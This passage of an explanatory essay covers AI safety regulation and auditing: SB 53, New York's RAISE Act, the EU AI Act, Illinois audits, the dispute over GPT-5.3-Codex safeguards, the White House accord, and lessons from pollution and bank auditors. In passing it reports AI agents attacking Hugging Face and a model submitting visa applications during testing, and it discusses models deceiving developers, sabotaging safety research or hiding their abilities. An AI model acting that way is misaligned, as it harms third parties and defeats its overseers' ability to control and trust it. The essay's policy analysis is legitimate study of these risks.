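Starting training in January would not by itself count against Anthropic, because a company that had finished its security work would also start then. Extending the delay would be better evidence of sincerity if the chips were ready, because Anthropic would be giving up more time to its rivals. The 14-day wait may remain untested in February if Anthropic has not finished training a new frontier model by then.

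An evaluator's confirmation that the November run was ready would be stronger evidence than any further statement from Amodei. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic held back a run it could have started, and that an evaluator would confirm this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such cases, the evaluator would confirm 54 real delays and 4 false ones, so a confirmation would raise the outsider's estimate to 93%. If the evaluator could not confirm the delay, the estimate would fall to 14%.

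METR already has staff inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so it may be able to see the training schedule. It could report whether the run was ready without revealing the model's size or how Anthropic planned to train it.

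## Government rules and outside audits

METR can look at Anthropic's training schedule only because Anthropic gave it access. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest AI developers to disclose some information. Much of this goes only to officials, while the public gets a shorter version that the company has edited.

### What officials see and the public does not

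The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

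A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This comes close to Thompson's rule that the public should be able to debate a secret without learning it. But nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction, and the company does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. An official would have to ask for one, presumably during an investigation.

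The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report that the public cannot obtain through a records request. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The largest developers must also summarise, normally every three months, any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. From 2027 the office will give legislators an annual report of anonymised and combined information about incidents.

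The rule on internal use matters for models such as Anthropic's Model 2. SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to others, so a confidential summary would have been enough for Model 2.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack only if it fell under that exception. Alarming incidents could therefore occur in a year when none are reported.

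The following month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

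European officials can see much more. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to give the Commission and its AI Office their full safety framework, and a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. They may redact these only where national security law requires it. They also agree to have independent evaluators test each model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Commission can demand documents from any developer, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

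The public may see less in Europe than in California. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Officials must keep the rest confidential.

| Rules | The public sees | Officials also see | Who redacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks; summaries of risk assessments at release | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The company, which must give reasons |
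| New York, from 2027 | Frameworks; reports at release | Incident reports | The company, on similar grounds |
| EU | Summaries of training data; some safety summaries | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents; the model itself if they ask | The company, for the public version |
| Illinois, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Frameworks; a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The company, but its auditor sees the full text |

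Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the state's law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must explain every failure to comply. The company has 30 days to publish the results.

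Lawyers disagree about what the state will receive. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a duty to send officials the redacted report, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a duty to provide a copy on request. If Morrison Foerster is right, officials will routinely get the same redacted report as everyone else, and only the auditor and the company will have read the full report.

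Illinois also requires quarterly summaries of risk from internal use (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins).

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Altman described it as the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions (Fortune (2026)).

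Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

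OpenAI published the framework before it released the model, so outsiders can settle part of this dispute by checking whether the text makes the safeguards depend on autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it already had a reason to prefer the narrower reading, so the clarification is weak evidence of what the framework originally meant. A dated internal document showing that staff had always read the clause this way would be much stronger evidence. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

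Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason for doubt, but a benchmark of software tasks may not measure the kind of autonomy that would let a model evade its developer. OpenAI's tests were also indirect, so even someone who read all of them might remain unsure.

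SB 53 bans companies from making misleading statements about their own frameworks, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's claim that it had complied might qualify. But the act separately requires companies to comply with their frameworks, and the exception does not cover that duty, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if it believed its claim.

Public evidence supports the complaint more strongly on OpenAI's wording than on danger. OpenAI admitted that the text was ambiguous, even though this went against its interest, and a company that writes its own rules is responsible for making them clear. No public evidence shows that the missing safeguards led to any harm.

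California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 the office had announced no finding. The office would have given the same answer whether or not it was investigating, so its refusal is not evidence either way. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

Even if OpenAI is found to have broken the law, it might pay little. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, puts SB 53's civil penalties at up to $1 million. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. The law makes it riskier for a company to break its own promises, but does little to stop it from replacing them with weaker ones. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the clause before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who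 founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before SB 53, critics had only voluntary promises to rely on. In 2023 Google and six other companies made safety commitments to the White House, including a promise to publish reports on significant new models. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Google made further promises about transparency at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

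Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. On 16 April it published a six-page model card, which critics found thin, and it released a fuller version later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but no regulator had the power to decide whether it had.

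SB 53 would now require a report by the day of release, but Google's explanation might still be a partial defense. Under the act, giving others access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it. That exception seems intended for testers, and a company would struggle to apply it to a model open to anyone. SB 53 also requires only summaries, so a document with as little detail as Google's first one might satisfy it.

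### The White House Accord

The US federal government has again relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed and drafted it. The one-page accord sets no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

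Trump says top tech firms have signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised to establish internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" and set up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

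On 3 December the White House announced that, by the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

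It is unclear what the auditors are supposed to examine. Rugaber and colleagues describe them as assessing whether the companies' controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes them as checking whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. According to the White House statement, they are hired "to monitor model safety" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor could find that every control worked as planned and still think a model was unsafe because the company had planned too few controls.

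Other important terms are also missing:

- who qualifies as independent, and whether a consulting firm that already works for the company would count
- what the auditor may see, including models the company uses only internally
- whether the public, or even the government, will receive the auditor's findings
- what happens if a company hires nobody or ignores the findings

The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Each company writes its own minimum standards and can hire its auditor a month before they are due. The auditor could help by exposing weak standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be checking its own work.

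The task force that oversees the accord may fill some of these gaps. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Days earlier it had told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

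Some federal arrangements are secret. Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government was keeping its voluntary rulebook for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller companies. The law firm Linklaters notes that the NSA uses a classified process to decide which models fall under a June executive order, so a developer may not know the threshold until it has crossed it. Secrecy may stop companies from tuning their models to fall just below a threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies have followed the rules.

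### What different audits can establish

An "audit" can be anything from two weeks of reading the company's own slides to a permanent team with access to its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. Higher levels give readers more confidence because the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Access needed | Feasible now? |
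|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Checks particular systems for a limited time | Some private information, most of it supplied by the company | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Also assesses risks across the whole company | More internal information, with less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures | Deep enough to test claims that lower levels take for granted | No |
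| AAL-4 | Checks continuously and can rule out significant deception | Enough to discover records or systems the company has hidden or faked | No |

Depending on the level of the audit, the auditor might need to examine the model's internals, study how the company trained it and divides computing power between projects, read governance records, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

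What an audit could establish about Anthropic's six-week delay depends on its level. At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm that the schedule Anthropic provided gave a November start date. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare that schedule with board records and ask the engineers whether the run was ready. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the company had prepared a false schedule for the audit. Most outsiders would be satisfied with AAL-2, since faking a schedule would require many people to keep quiet.

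Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced. Several contributors work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits, so their claim that the world needs many more auditors deserves careful scrutiny. That is less reason to doubt the levels themselves, which make it harder to sell a superficial audit as a thorough one. The companies that signed the White House accord could state which level their auditors will work to without revealing any secrets.

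### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access is of little use if auditors are afraid to report what they find. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

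Under the existing rules, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles of soot and dust. The researchers had the measurements repeated and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

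- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so dishonest individuals cannot explain the whole problem.

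In the original figures, a clean audit was weak evidence that a plant met the particulate limit. Of 100 plants, 41 met the limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if all 41 passed, a pass raised the chance that a plant was within the limit only from 41% to 44% (41 of 93). If the reforms had removed 80% of the false passes and pollution had stayed the same, about 10 false passes would have remained beside the 41 correct ones, and a plant that passed would have had an 80% chance of being within the limit.

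The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Auditing factories in Gujarat also differs from auditing AI companies. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, but two evaluators may disagree about how to test a model for deception. Gujarat's auditors faced little public attention, whereas a prominent AI evaluator that passed a dangerous model could lose its reputation.

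Still, the experiment suggests a weakness in the Illinois law. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses its auditor and can hire a more lenient one the following year. A state could instead collect the fees from developers, then assign and pay the auditors itself. It could also have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the model. Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can do the work, but the state could take over payment before there are more.

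### What bank supervision shows about capture

Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside AI companies. In his November essay, he also proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

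Capture can also mean that supervisors come to see things as the company does. This problem has long been familiar in banking, because US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described a culture that valued consensus and deferred too much to the banks. One person told him that new examiners showed signs of capture within three weeks.

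Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed two years later and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her because of her findings. She had secretly recorded many of the conversations, and ProPublica and *This American Life* made parts of them public in 2014. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation, so the court never decided whether she was right about the bank. The recordings are good evidence of how cautiously some supervisors spoke to Goldman, but they come from one team at one bank.

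*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, studies US banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, on a schedule the banks did not control. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The rules were identical, so the difference must have come from how the supervisors applied them. The researchers linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to smaller resources. They found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later.

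This suggests that banning people from moving between evaluators and AI companies, though sensible, would not be enough. A government that regards AI companies as important to economic growth or to competition with China could be lenient even if no one had a personal interest. A second supervisor with different priorities can reveal this leniency, as long as the two examine the same company separately.

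Close supervision also has benefits. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks, some of which received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and had more stable results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. All three worked for the New York Fed, so they had some interest in finding that supervision works.

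Embedded AI evaluators will probably face stronger pressure than bank examiners, because an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank cannot send a government examiner home. Amodei's proposal would fix this if the law gave evaluators a right to stay. It would still have to settle who employs them, how often they rotate between companies, and whether they may publish a disagreement with their own superiors. Segarra's case suggests that being free to publish such disagreements matters as much as access.

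### Auditing without a settled standard

An accountant can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules that took decades to develop. No comparable rules define how much evidence is enough to call an AI model safe. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these barely exist for frontier AI. A critic could reasonably argue that an audit without established standards would make a company's own opinion look more scientific than it is.

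The objection applies fully to an audit that declares a model safe, but much less to one that checks what a company did. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have established without a theory of AI safety whether the safeguards existed on the day of release, how staff had previously interpreted the disputed clause, and whether the Safety Advisory Group decided before or after the launch that the model lacked autonomy. The auditor could not have settled whether OpenAI's indirect tests were good enough, but could have reported that experts disagreed.

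Auditors already have rules for checking non-financial information, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept such a job only if there are suitable criteria to judge against, which means, among other things, that different auditors could apply them fairly consistently. A promise to run a named test before every release meets that requirement, but a promise to maintain "robust" safeguards meets it only if the company also says what would count as robust.

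Detailed standards don't guarantee good audits either. The PCAOB, the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies, found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. In those audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts were not necessarily wrong, and the inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits. But the figure shows why Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors.

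They think AI auditing needs high standards to avoid becoming a box-ticking exercise, and they warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. An annual audit in Illinois will mostly describe models the company has already replaced. Unless the auditor returns whenever the company makes a major change, the audit will be more useful as evidence about the company's habits than about its latest model.

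Until better standards exist, auditors can at least list the claims they could not test and explain why, because otherwise a company could get a report that lists fewer problems by making vaguer promises.
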